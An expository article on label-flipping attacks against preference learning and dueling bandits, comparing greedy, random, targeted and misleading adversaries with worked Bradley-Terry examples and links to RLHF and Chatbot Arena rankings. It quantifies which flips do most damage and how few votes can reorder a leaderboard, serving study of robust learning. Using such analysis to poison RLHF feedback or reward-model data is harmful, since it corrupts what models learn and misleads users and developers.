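# Label-flipping attacks on preference feedback: greedy, random, targeted and misleading adversaries

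## From pairwise preferences to a ranking

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want from the choices they make. It usually relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two chatbot answers, two films or two routes for a self-driving car and chooses the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate how good each option is, then ranks or recommends options accordingly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fitting language models to human judgement, relies on these comparisons. A label-flipping attack reverses some of the choices before they reach the program, without changing the options or the learning method.

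Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, studied label-flipping attacks on a learner that chooses its own comparisons. They simulated four adversaries (greedy, random, targeted and misleading) that differ in how they choose which labels to flip.

### Labels, rewards and win probabilities

A preference label l records the answer to one comparison between options a and b. It is 1 if the person prefers a and 0 if the person prefers b. Behind the labels the model places a reward r(x,a), a number for how good option a is in context x, where the context is whatever the learner knows about the situation, such as the user or the question asked. Nobody observes the reward. Di and colleagues assume that it is linear:

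r(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩

Here φ(x,a) is a known list of d numbers, called features, that describe the option in its context, θ is an unknown list of d weights, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". Suppose two features of a chatbot answer matter, accuracy and brevity, with true weights θ = (3, 0.5). An answer with features (0.8, 0.2) has reward 2.5, and one with features (0.4, 0.6) has reward 1.5.

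People do not pick the better option every time. A link function σ turns the difference in reward into the probability that a wins:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to turn the difference z between two options into a chance of winning. The function rises with the difference, and σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so swapping the two options swaps their chances. The win probability q is the chance that the truly better option wins an honest comparison. For the two answers above, the difference is 1, so q is σ(1), or about 0.73. A difference of 0.1 gives a q of only 0.52, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

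Ernst Zermelo studied a version of the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) attributes the model's popularity to the fact that it is easy to interpret and needs little computation, and notes that people find it much easier to compare two things than to rank a whole list. Other models use different link functions. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, for example, uses one based on the normal distribution.

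All of these models make the strong assumption that each option has a single reward. This rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Real preferences sometimes contain such cycles, and then there may be no best option. Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, count strong assumptions about preferences among the main limits of existing methods.

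### Estimating the rewards and sorting them

The learner has to recover θ from labels. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the θ under which the labels received would have been most probable. Write φᵢ for the feature difference of the i-th pair, φ(xᵢ,aᵢ) − φ(xᵢ,bᵢ), and oᵢ for the label that the learner received. Under the Bradley-Terry model the estimate solves

λθ + Σᵢ (σ(⟨φᵢ, θ⟩) − oᵢ) φᵢ = 0

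Each comparison contributes the predicted probability minus the actual answer, multiplied by the feature difference. If the model gives option a a 0.73 probability of winning and it wins, the contribution is −0.27φᵢ. If it loses, the contribution is +0.73φᵢ, so a surprising answer affects the estimate more than an expected one. The estimate is the θ at which all the terms sum to zero. The first term, with a small constant λ, keeps the weights moderate. Without it, an option that had won every comparison would get an infinite score.

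Once the learner has an estimate, it can compute a reward for every option and sort the options by reward. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe rating items on a single scale and ordering them by rating as a popular approach to ranking.

One example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes its leaderboard as the special case in which the features only identify the option. The feature difference for a vote has a 1 in the first model's place, a −1 in the second's and zeros elsewhere, and θ is the list of the models' scores. Adding the same number to every score changes no win probability, so the votes determine the scores only up to an additive constant. The site sets that constant by fixing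 one reference model's score at 1,114.

An error in θ changes the ranking only if it reverses the sign of the estimated gap between two options. Ranking distances measure how much of the order has changed.

### One round of a dueling bandit

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses which pairs to compare, one at a time, instead of learning from a fixed dataset of pairs. The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, because the player learns only about the arms they pull. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) traces the dueling version to Yue and colleagues in 2012 and the addition of context to Dudík and colleagues in 2015. Round t goes as follows.

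1. The learner sees the context xₜ, for instance a user's question.
2. It picks two options, aₜ and bₜ. The rule of Di and colleagues picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for pairs whose feature difference past comparisons have covered poorly.
3. A person compares the two, which produces the clean label lₜ. An adversary may tamper with it on the way. The learner receives the observed label oₜ.
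4. The learner adds the pair and the observed label to its record and solves the likelihood equation again, and the new estimate guides the next choice.

Step 2 includes a bonus because a learner that always chose the options it currently ranked highest could settle on a mediocre one after a few unlucky answers and never detect the mistake.

Regret measures how well the learner does. With aₜ* for the best option in round t and r* for the true reward, Di and colleagues define it as

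Regret(T) = Σₜ [2r*(xₜ,aₜ*) − r*(xₜ,aₜ) − r*(xₜ,bₜ)], summed over rounds 1 to T

If the best available answer has reward 2.5 and the learner shows it beside an answer with reward 1.5, the regret for that round is 1. Regret is zero only when both answers shown are as good as the best. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, multiplies this quantity by one half, so the same round has a regret of 0.5. "Weak" regret counts only the better of the two answers.

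Regret depends on the true rewards, so an experimenter can compute it in a simulation but the learner cannot. The usual goal, stated for example in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Without an adversary, good methods for the linear model achieve regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many rounds increases regret only about tenfold. An adversary that keeps the learner choosing badly makes regret grow in proportion to T instead.

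### Flips, the flip budget and the missing ground truth

A flip replaces the clean label l with 1 − l. The flip budget C is the largest number of labels the adversary may flip over all rounds. When feedback is a numerical reward, corruptions can vary in size, so theorists have to choose between counting the corrupted rounds and adding up the sizes of the corruptions. A flip always has size 1, so the two measures are equal.

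The budget reflects practical limits on the attacker. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) caps the number of flips in a fixed dataset and gives some reasons for doing so. Malware that submits false answers reaches only some users' devices, fake accounts take effort to create, and an attacker who bribes annotators has limited money.

A preference label can't be checked by looking at the items compared, as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" can, because it reflects a person's taste or judgement. Wu and colleagues point out that even manual screening cannot reliably pick out poisoned answers, since an odd answer may be an honest but unusual preference. They add that platforms often collect these answers over the internet from people they cannot identify.

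The randomness in the model makes checking even harder. With q = 0.73, the worse answer wins 27 of every 100 honest comparisons on average, so a single label that favours it is no evidence of tampering. It would take many fresh answers about the same pair to expose a distorted win share, but a learner facing a new context in each round seldom sees the same comparison twice.

### What one flip does to the estimate

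When people have compared two options n times, the natural estimate of the probability that one beats the other is the share of comparisons it won. Flipping one label moves that share by exactly 1/n, which is 0.1 after 10 comparisons and 0.001 after 1,000. If the better option has won 7 of 10, flipping two of its wins produces a tie, and flipping a third puts the worse option ahead. If it has won 731 of 1,000, the adversary needs 232 flips to put the worse option ahead.

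Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated reward gap for such a pair is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, leaving out the small λ term. With 7 wins and 3 losses, the gap is 0.85, and one flip lowers it by 0.44 to 0.41. With 731 wins and 269 losses, one flip lowers the gap by only 0.005.

The linear model, in which options share features, works in a similar way. In the likelihood equation, the observed label appears only in the product oᵢφᵢ, so flipping oᵢ between 0 and 1 shifts the left-hand side by exactly ±φᵢ, regardless of θ and the other labels. Di and colleagues use this in their proof, where flips enter the estimate's error as an extra sum of the flipped pairs' feature differences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) relies on the same property in direct preference optimization, a method that tunes a language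 model on a fixed set of comparisons without first estimating rewards. For the simplified class of models the paper analyses, a flip shifts the training gradient by a constant multiple of the feature difference, so a defender can compute the potential impact of every flip before training.

To restore the balance, θ has to move. How far depends on how strongly the other comparisons hold it in place, which the information matrix expresses:

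Λ = λI + Σⱼ σ′(⟨φⱼ, θ⟩) φⱼφⱼᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and σ′ is the slope of the link function. A first-order approximation then gives

change in the estimate ≈ ± Λ⁻¹φᵢ

For a single pair without the λ term, Λ reduces to nq(1 − q), with q estimated from the observed win share. With 7 wins in 10, the predicted move is 0.48 and the true move is 0.44. With 731 wins in 1,000, the two agree to two significant figures.

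The approximation becomes less accurate when many labels change at once. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) used the same kind of formula in ordinary classification to find sets of training labels whose reversal should change a given prediction. Retraining with those labels reversed changed the prediction in 51% to 87% of the cases where the formula had found a set, depending on the dataset and the features. The formula is therefore a good guide to which labels matter, but it is less reliable for judging whether a particular set is large enough to change the prediction.

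Some flips do much more damage than others because of the inverse matrix. Suppose a learner has made 400 comparisons between answers that differ only in accuracy and 8 between answers that differ only in brevity. Suppose also that each difference has length 1, the rewards are nearly equal (so the slope σ′ is about ¼) and λ = 1. The information is then 1 + 100 = 101 for accuracy and 1 + 2 = 3 for brevity. Flipping an accuracy label moves the accuracy weight by about 0.01, while flipping a brevity label moves the brevity weight by about 0.33, over thirty times as far. Flipping a brevity label also affects answers outside the flipped pair, because the brevity weight enters the estimated reward of every answer, including those nobody has compared yet.

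How much the learner can infer from a set of comparisons depends on how closely matched the options are, as well as on the number of comparisons. The logistic slope is 0.25 when two options are equally good but only about 0.018 when their rewards differ by 4, so a comparison with a nearly certain result teaches the learner very little. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the corresponding point about ranking, where the information matrix depends on both which items were compared and how far apart they are in quality. A direction that the learner has explored only through lopsided comparisons is therefore still poorly estimated. Weighted estimation, the defence that Di and colleagues propose, gives less weight to labels from poorly covered directions.

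The timing of a flip also matters. If a pair has met 1,000 times, a flip in its fifth comparison has the same effect on the final win share as a flip in its nine-hundredth. But the early flip was a fifth of the evidence when it arrived, and the learner was already acting on the resulting estimate and incurring regret. The estimate also determines which data an online learner collects next. If early flips make a good option look poor, the learner chooses it less often, so the unflipped labels that would correct the mistake arrive slowly. The exploration bonus works against this by sending the learner back to neglected directions. Delayed feedback makes the problem worse because, as Oh notes, it leaves the learner with fewer labels, each with disproportionate influence.

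A large dataset does not protect a ranking when an adversary has only a tiny gap to close. Huang and colleagues removed 2 of the 57,477 human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset, and the top two models changed places. Both votes were losses by the second-placed model, to opponents ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing a vote changes the fitting equation by the prediction error times the feature difference, whereas flipping it changes the equation by the whole feature difference. To first order, then, flipping those two votes would have moved the scores at least as far.

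## What each adversary knows

A few well-chosen flips can do more harm than many careless ones, but an adversary needs information to choose them well. The four adversaries that Di and colleagues simulated differ mainly in how much information they use.

### Four rules

Each adversary follows its rule until it has made C flips:

- Greedy attack: the adversary flips every label from the first round onwards, so it has spent its budget after C rounds.
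- Random attack: in each round the adversary flips the label with a fixed probability p.
- Targeted attack (the "Adversarial Attack" in the original paper): the adversary flips a label only when it agrees with the true preference, meaning that the winner had a better than even chance of winning.
- Misleading attack: the adversary picks one inferior option and flips labels so that this option wins every comparison it appears in.

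| Attack | Clean label | Selected pair | True preferences | Option to promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Inverts it without reading it | Not used | Not used | None |
| Random | Inverts it without reading it | Not used | Not used | None |
| Targeted | Checks whether the better option won | Used | Used in every round, to tell which of the two is better | None |
| Misleading | Checks whether the promoted option lost | Checks whether the promoted option is in it | Used once, to pick an inferior option | One |

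Greedy and random attacks are uninformed, while targeted and misleading attacks are informed. Uninformed attacks require only the ability to invert labels, which a script can do by swapping 0s and 1s without any record of what the person compared.

For the targeted adversary, knowing the "true preferences" only means knowing which of the two options is better, not by how much, so it needs neither θ nor the win probability q. Suppose the learner compares the two chatbot answers with rewards 2.5 and 1.5. The targeted adversary flips the label if the person picks the better answer and leaves it alone if the person picks the worse one, which happens 27% of the time. The greedy adversary would flip the label even when the person picks the worse answer, which would give the learner a correct label.

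The misleading adversary must know whether its option is in the pair, and on which side, because a label of 1 means only that the first option won. It uses the true ranking only once, to check that the option it promotes is inferior. An attacker with a product to sell can skip this check. In *Dueling Bandit*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues designed a similar attack that promotes a chosen option without knowing the true win probabilities.

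### Committing before or after the pair is chosen

*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) studies an adversary that acts earlier in the round. Its model has K options and a win probability for each pair, with no rewards or features. One option beats every other more than half the time. A round goes as follows.

1. Every pair of options receives a random outcome, drawn according to that pair's win probability.
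2. The adversary sees the whole table of outcomes and reverses any entries it likes.
3. The learner picks a pair and sees the outcome for that pair alone.

This is a pre-action adversary. It remembers the learner's past choices and has unlimited computing power, but it must commit before it knows which pair the learner will pick. The adversary of Di and colleagues is post-action and sees both the pair and the clean label before deciding whether to flip.

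The pre-action adversary knows more in one respect, because it sees the outcomes of comparisons that the learner never looks at. After a few hundred rounds, it could estimate every win probability from them. Lyu and colleagues doubt that many real attackers have access to every outcome in advance, and Di and colleagues argue that a real adversary usually knows which options were selected when it acts.

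A pre-action adversary doesn't know which pair the learner will choose. Ten options form 45 pairs, so to be certain of reversing the label that the learner receives, the adversary may have to reverse all 45 outcomes, while a post-action adversary reverses only one. Agarwal and colleagues count every reversed entry, so they would count that round as 45 (counting each pair once), while Di and colleagues would count it as 1. Some other work on pre-action adversaries counts only the largest corruption in each round. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, compare that measure with their own post-action measure and show that the post-action total is never larger. The same value of C can therefore describe very different amounts of tampering in two papers.

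A learner can exploit the pre-action adversary's ignorance by choosing at random. The learner of Agarwal and colleagues keeps a current favourite and draws its opponent from a probability distribution. Even an adversary that knows the distribution does not know the draw, so it cannot single out the next comparison. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes the same division of knowledge for numerical rewards, where the adversary may know the learner's policy and history but not its current action.

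Randomness gives no such protection against a post-action adversary, which acts after the draw, and can even help the attacker. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why this happens when a learner divides each observed reward by the probability of the action it drew, a standard correction for uneven sampling. If an action has a probability of 0.01, one unit of corruption in a round where the learner draws it moves the reward estimate by 100. A post-action adversary can wait for such a round, whereas a pre-action adversary must commit before the draw and succeeds only once in a hundred attempts on average, which cancels the large weight in expectation.

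If the learner does not randomise, the two kinds of adversary differ much less in what they know. Di and colleagues' learner always picks the pair with the highest score, so anyone with its past data and the current context could compute the pair in advance.

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees the clean label before deciding whether to flip it. By then the learner has fixed how much weight the label will get, so flipping it can't change the weight.

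### Two meanings of weak and strong

Bandit researchers usually call an adversary weak if it commits to its corruption before the learner acts and strong if it can respond to the learner's action. Oh makes the same distinction and classes the learner of Di and colleagues as a defence against strong corruption. Di and Gu also use the terms this way.

Di and colleagues use this sense in their theory and a different one in their experiments. In the experiments, they call the greedy and random attacks weak because their rules don't depend on the learner's choices, and the targeted and misleading attacks strong because their rules are based on exploiting those choices. But in their simulation the adversary observes the pair and the label in every round, whichever attack it carries out. The greedy adversary is therefore strong in its timing, even though it makes weak use of the information it has.

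The two distinctions are independent, because a pre-action adversary could follow any of the four rules. With ten options, it could carry out the greedy attack by reversing all 45 outcomes and the targeted attack by reversing every outcome in which the better option won. The misleading attack would need at most nine reversals, one for each opponent of the promoted option. In each case the learner would receive the same label as under a post-action adversary following the same rule, and only the number of reversals would differ.

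Di and colleagues mention a known technique that adapts a learner to an unknown flip budget, but it works only against weak adversaries, which choose their flips before seeing the selected pair. Good results against the greedy and random attacks would therefore not show that the technique is safe against an adversary that responds to the pair. A guarantee against every post-action adversary with C flips covers all four attacks.

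### General damage or a particular winner

"Weak" and "strong" also don't describe the adversary's goal. The greedy, random and targeted adversaries only make the learner's information worse, without promoting any particular answer. The misleading adversary wants one answer to win, and regret is a poor measure of whether it succeeds. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 2.5 and the adversary promotes one with a reward of 2.4. If the learner ends up showing the promoted answer on both sides of every comparison, the attack has succeeded completely, yet regret is only 0.2 per round. Lyu and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, the number of times the learner picks any other answer.

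The name "targeted" can be confusing. Yang and colleagues use it for an attacker that steers training towards a chosen outcome, which is closer to the misleading attack. In Di and colleagues' targeted attack, the targets are the correct labels.

An adversary might also want a particular option to lose, such as a rival company's product. None of the four rules is designed for this, but an adversary could reverse the misleading rule to do it.

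### Earlier attacks on numerical rewards

Similar attacks already existed for bandits that receive a number after each choice. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, assumed an adversary that knows every option and the true θ, and that sees both the chosen option and the random noise before it acts. They tested five attacks, some of them adapted from earlier work:

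- A chosen-arm attack leaves one option's reward alone and pushes every other reward down to the minimum, −1.
- A cheaper version pushes the other rewards only slightly below that of the chosen option, and leaves them alone if they are already low enough.
- A third version promotes whichever available option fits a false parameter vector best, so the promoted option can change with the context.
- The Flip-θ attack reverses the reward parameter, so that an option worth 0.4 appears to be worth −0.4.
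- The Top-N attack pushes the reward to −1 whenever the learner picks one of the best few options still in contention.

The chosen-arm attack resembles the misleading attack, though Di and colleagues discuss the earlier paper for its algorithm and bounds and do not present it as the source of their attacks. The chosen-arm adversary acts when the learner picks something other than the promoted option, whereas the misleading adversary can make its option win only when that option is in the pair. The attacks also differ in how much they change the feedback. If the promoted option is worth 0.1, the full chosen-arm attack lowers the reward of an option worth 0.4 by 1.4 units, and the smaller version, with the margin of 0.01 that Bogunovic and colleagues used, lowers it by 0.31. A label can't be partly flipped, so an attacker can reduce the corruption only by flipping less often, which Lyu and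 colleagues do by letting the promoted option lose some of its comparisons.

The Flip-θ attack has an exact counterpart among the four. If option a wins a clean comparison with probability σ(⟨θ, φ⟩), where φ is the feature difference, then after a flip on every label it wins with probability

1 − σ(⟨θ, φ⟩) = σ(⟨−θ, φ⟩)

This is the win probability for a person whose true weights are −θ, so until its budget runs out, the greedy adversary makes the learner's data look as if they came from someone with the opposite tastes. Bogunovic and colleagues class Flip-θ among the attacks that use knowledge of θ. With binary labels, the greedy adversary gets the same effect without knowing θ.

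The third version points to a difficulty when contexts change: an option that is inferior for one user may be the best for another, so a misleading adversary that always promotes the same option will sometimes help the learner. The adversary can avoid this by promoting whichever option is best under a false θ, but it then has to know the features of every available option in each round.

Bogunovic and colleagues also let their adversary use knowledge of how the learner works, which none of the four rules does. Their robust learner discards options in stages and is very cautious at first, so attacking in the opening rounds has little effect. They delayed the attack until the learner's allowance for corruption had fallen below the adversary's actual budget. The four adversaries of Di and colleagues don't wait until the learner is vulnerable, so tests with them may understate what an attacker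 who knows how the learner works could do.

### Who could carry out each attack

A careless annotator who clicks at random agrees with their own honest answer half the time, as in a random attack with p = ½. Yang and colleagues distinguish such noise, which comes from mistakes and limited expertise, from strategically chosen flips. The random attack models limited expertise less accurately than it models careless clicking, because someone who knows little about a subject probably makes more mistakes on close comparisons than on obvious ones.

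A hostile annotator who sees both items and gives the opposite of their honest answer is following the greedy rule, even though the attack looks informed. They reverse all their answers, including those in which their own taste was unusual. To follow the targeted rule, they would have to know what people in general prefer and answer honestly whenever they personally disagreed. A skilled annotator could often guess the general preference, but the simulated adversary always knows it. A single annotator also answers only some of the comparisons, so they could not corrupt all of the first C rounds unless they were the only person answering.

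Someone who buys accounts to promote a product fits the misleading attack best. This person can see which items are on offer through the accounts and needs only to vote for the product whenever it appears. Agarwal and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both give click fraud as a motivation, although one paper models a pre-action adversary and the other a post-action one. The post-action model suits click fraud better, because a person who clicks on what is already on the screen acts after the learner has chosen. Fake reviews written before a recommender uses them are closer to the pre-action model.

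The attacks available to an intruder in the feedback pipeline depend on where they get in. An intruder who can alter only a stream of binary labels is limited to the greedy and random attacks. The misleading attack also requires the identities of the two options being compared. The targeted attack requires those identities and some estimate of which option is better. An intruder who can read the learner's reward estimates could use those, at least once the learner has seen enough honest labels for them to be accurate.

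## Greedy, random and targeted flips

An adversary that knows which option is better does more damage per flip than one that doesn't, and its advantage grows as people's preferences get noisier. Counting wins in repeated comparisons of one pair shows how large the advantage is. The counts in this section are illustrative and assume that the better option wins each clean comparison independently with the same probability q.

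### The rules applied to ten labels

Each adversary stops after C flips. Until then, the greedy adversary flips every label, the random adversary flips each label with probability p, and the targeted adversary flips a label only if the better option won. The greedy attack is the random attack with p = 1. The targeted adversary never flips a comparison between two equally good options, because such a comparison has no correct label.

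Suppose the better option always comes first in the pair, so a label of 1 means it won, and suppose it wins 7 of 10 clean comparisons. Each adversary can flip three labels, and the random adversary happens to flip the second, fifth and eighth.

| Attack | Labels the learner receives | Wins for the better option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 | 7 |
| Greedy | 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 | 6 |
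| Random | 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 | 6 |
| Targeted | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 | 4 |

The greedy and random adversaries each turned one wrong label into a correct one, so each adversary's three flips reduced the better option's wins by only one. The targeted adversary left the third label unchanged, since it was already wrong, and used its last flip on the fourth. The learner therefore began with five wrong labels in a row, although the adversary had flipped only three of them.

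### What a flip costs the better option

An uninformed flip hits a correct label with probability q, which costs the better option a win. With probability 1 − q it hits a wrong label and gives the better option a win. The average cost is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 wins

A targeted flip always removes one win, so it does as much damage as 1/(2q − 1) uninformed flips do on average.

| q | Average wins lost per uninformed flip | Uninformed flips that match one targeted flip | Targeted flips to tie 1,000 comparisons | Uninformed flips to tie 1,000 comparisons |
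|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 450 | 500 |

An uninformed adversary must flip half of all the labels to produce a tie on average, however lopsided the pair is. But a targeted adversary needs to flip only a share q − ½ of them, which is small when the two options are close.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the value of a targeted flip relative to an uninformed one depends on the difference in reward between the two options. For the two chatbot answers with rewards 2.5 and 1.5, one targeted flip is worth about 2.2 uninformed ones. It would be worth about 20 if the rewards differed by 0.1, and only 1.1 if they differed by 3. If people always chose the better option, the greedy and targeted attacks would be identical. Knowing the true preference helps an adversary only because honest people sometimes choose the worse option,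 and an adversary without that knowledge wastes flips on those choices.

However, the advantage is largest when q is close to one half, which happens only when the two rewards are nearly equal and a mistake harms the learner least.

In 20 comparisons with q = 0.7, the better option wins 14 on average. Five random flips reduce its expected wins by 5 × 0.4 = 2, so it still leads 12 to 8. Five targeted flips reverse the order by leaving it with 9 wins to 11. It would take 11 random flips to bring its expected wins below 10.

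Even with honest labels, the better option would end up behind by chance in 1.7% of such sets of 20. Five random flips raise that to about 11%, and five targeted flips to about 58%.

Unlike the simulated adversary of Di and colleagues, a real attacker would sometimes be wrong about which option is better. Suppose it guesses the better option correctly with probability k, whatever the label turns out to be, and flips the labels that agree with its guess. The average cost per flip is then

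[kq − (1 − k)(1 − q)] / [kq + (1 − k)(1 − q)]

When k = ½, this is again 2q − 1, so guessing by coin toss is no better than flipping blindly. When k = 0.8 and q = 0.7, it is about 0.81, twice the 0.4 of an uninformed flip. An annotator with a fair idea of what most people prefer could therefore cause most of the damage that the simulated adversary does.

### Random flips weaken the preference

While a random attack lasts, the better option wins an observed comparison in two ways: it wins the clean comparison and the adversary leaves the label alone, or it loses and the adversary flips the label. The observed win probability is

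q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = ½ + (1 − 2p)(q − ½)

Flipping each label at random with probability p multiplies the better option's margin over one half by 1 − 2p. If that option's true win probability is q = 0.7, its observed win probability is 0.6 when p = 0.25 and 0.54 when p = 0.4. As long as p is below one half, the better option still wins more often than not, so enough data will reveal the correct order. When p is exactly one half, the labels carry no information about the pair, and above that the order reverses.

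The attack increases the number of comparisons the learner needs to tell a small margin from a tie. That number grows roughly with one over the square of the margin, so the attack multiplies it by about 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 4 for p = 0.25 and 25 for p = 0.4.

Random flips also distort the reward gaps between options. With p = 0.25, no option can win more than 75% of its observed comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the apparent reward gap for a pair with q = 0.7 falls from 0.85 to 0.41, a little under half its true size. For a pair with q = 0.95, it falls from 2.94 to 0.97, about a third. Each pair keeps its order, but a model with shared features has to fit all the pairs with one set of weights, and the uneven shrinkage can change the relative sizes of those weights.

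The flip budget limits the attack's effect. With C = 10 and p = 0.25, the attack lasts for 40 comparisons on average, and at q = 0.7 the better option wins about 24 of them instead of 28. The better option stays ahead on average, and its observed share of wins rises back towards 0.7 after the budget runs out.

### Greedy flips put the loss at the start

At q = 0.7, ten greedy flips also reduce the better option's wins by four on average. Over 100 comparisons of the pair, its expected wins fall from 70 to 66 under either attack.

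The timing differs, which matters to an online learner. During the first ten comparisons, the observed win probability is fully reversed to 1 − q, and the better option trails by 3 wins to 7 on average. The next ten comparisons are clean and go 7 to 3 in its favour on average, which ties the two options at 10 wins each.

The same holds for any q above one half. Each flipped comparison moves the expected lead by 2q − 1 in the wrong direction, and each clean comparison moves it back by the same amount. After n flipped comparisons, n clean ones bring the expected lead back to zero, so a greedy attack with budget C misleads the learner about the pair for roughly the first 2C comparisons. Noise weakens the attack and the recovery equally, so a noisier pair takes no longer to recover.

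A random attack with p above one half also leaves a deficit, but a smaller one. Once the attack has used up its budget, the learner needs C(2 − 1/p) clean comparisons to cancel the deficit. For C = 10 and p = 0.75 that is about 7, compared with 10 for the greedy attack.

### Targeted flips leave only wrong labels

Until its budget runs out, the targeted adversary flips every correct label and leaves every wrong one unchanged, so the learner receives only wrong labels. Di and colleagues say this is why the attack was so damaging in their simulation. The adversary uses a flip only when the better option wins, which happens with probability q, so a budget of C flips lasts for about C/q comparisons. At q = 0.7, ten flips last for about 14 comparisons.

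Recovery is slow because a deficit of C/q shrinks by only 2q − 1 per clean comparison. The learner needs

C / [q(2q − 1)]

clean comparisons to return to even. For C = 10 and q = 0.7 this is about 36, against 10 after a greedy attack. A greedy attack leaves an average deficit of 4 at this q, while the targeted attack leaves one of about 14.

| q (C = 10) | Comparisons under targeted attack | Clean comparisons to return to even, targeted | Clean comparisons to return to even, greedy |
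|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 35.7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 10 |

The attacked and clean comparisons total 2C/(2q − 1) for the targeted attack and 2C for the greedy one. The targeted attack therefore misleads the learner for 1/(2q − 1) times as long, the same ratio as for the damage per flip.

A targeted attack also makes the wrong labels unusually consistent. Under a greedy attack, the learner's data look like those of a person with opposite tastes who is as inconsistent as anyone else, whereas under a targeted attack that person is perfectly consistent. The estimated reward gap would then be infinite without the small constant λ in the likelihood equation, so in the opening rounds λ determines how strongly the learner favors the wrong answer. The same problem arises when the pairs change from round to round, because every label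 still agrees with the reversed weights −θ.

At the start, the learner has no information about how noisy its users are, and 14 identical answers are what it would receive if one option really were far better. With that information, it might flag the streak as suspicious, because someone who honestly preferred the worse option 70% of the time would choose it 14 times in a row with a probability of only 0.7%.

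### The learner may stop asking

The recovery times assume that the learner keeps comparing the pair. But an online learner avoids options that look poor, so if early flips make it drop the best option, it never makes the clean comparisons needed to recover.

Suppose a simple learner compares two options and permanently drops one as soon as it trails by 8 wins. With honest labels and q = 0.7, the chance that it ever drops the better option is about 0.1%. A random attack with p = 0.25 cannot raise the chance above 4%, even with an unlimited budget. Ten greedy flips raise it to about 21%. A targeted adversary with a budget of ten always succeeds because it can make the first eight labels wrong, which takes fewer than six flips on average. The learner then never makes the 36 clean comparisons that would undo the attack, because it has already dropped the better option.

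*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes this weakness in ordinary bandits, where the learner tries one option at a time and receives a numerical reward. A standard method called active arm elimination tries the options in turn and keeps an average reward for each, with a margin of error that shrinks with more observations. When the gap between two averages exceeds their combined margins, the method permanently discards the lower option. An adversary can get the best option discarded by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to log T, where T is the total number of rounds. A run of a million rounds therefore takes only about twice as many corruptions as a run of a thousand, but the learner goes without the best option for about a thousand times as long.

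Agarwal and colleagues show that existing dueling bandit algorithms can also have regret proportional to T after corruption of order (log T)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest amount by which the best option's probability of beating another option exceeds one half. Their adversary acts before the learner picks a pair, so an adversary that sees the pair first should need no more flips.

One widely used algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), does not discard options permanently. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, RUCB makes an optimistic estimate of the probability that option i beats option j by taking i's share of wins in the N comparisons between them and adding √(α ln t / N), where t is the round number and α is a constant. Option i remains a candidate for the best option only if this estimate is at least one half against every rival, so a bad record against one rival is enough to rule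 it out. The estimate rises slowly with ln t and can eventually make the option a candidate again, but this may take a long time. With α = 1, an option that has lost all 20 comparisons with a rival becomes a candidate again around round 150, and one that has lost all 30 around round 1,800. It can return sooner if the learner picks it as an opponent for the current favourite and it wins.

This weakness is hard to avoid in a learner that learns efficiently from clean data. To keep its regret very low, a learner must rarely try options that look bad, which slows its recovery. Lykouris and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary bandits. For any learner whose regret grows only logarithmically on clean data, and any small ε > 0, there is a case in which corruption of order T^ε causes regret of the same order, with a probability that does not vanish as T grows.

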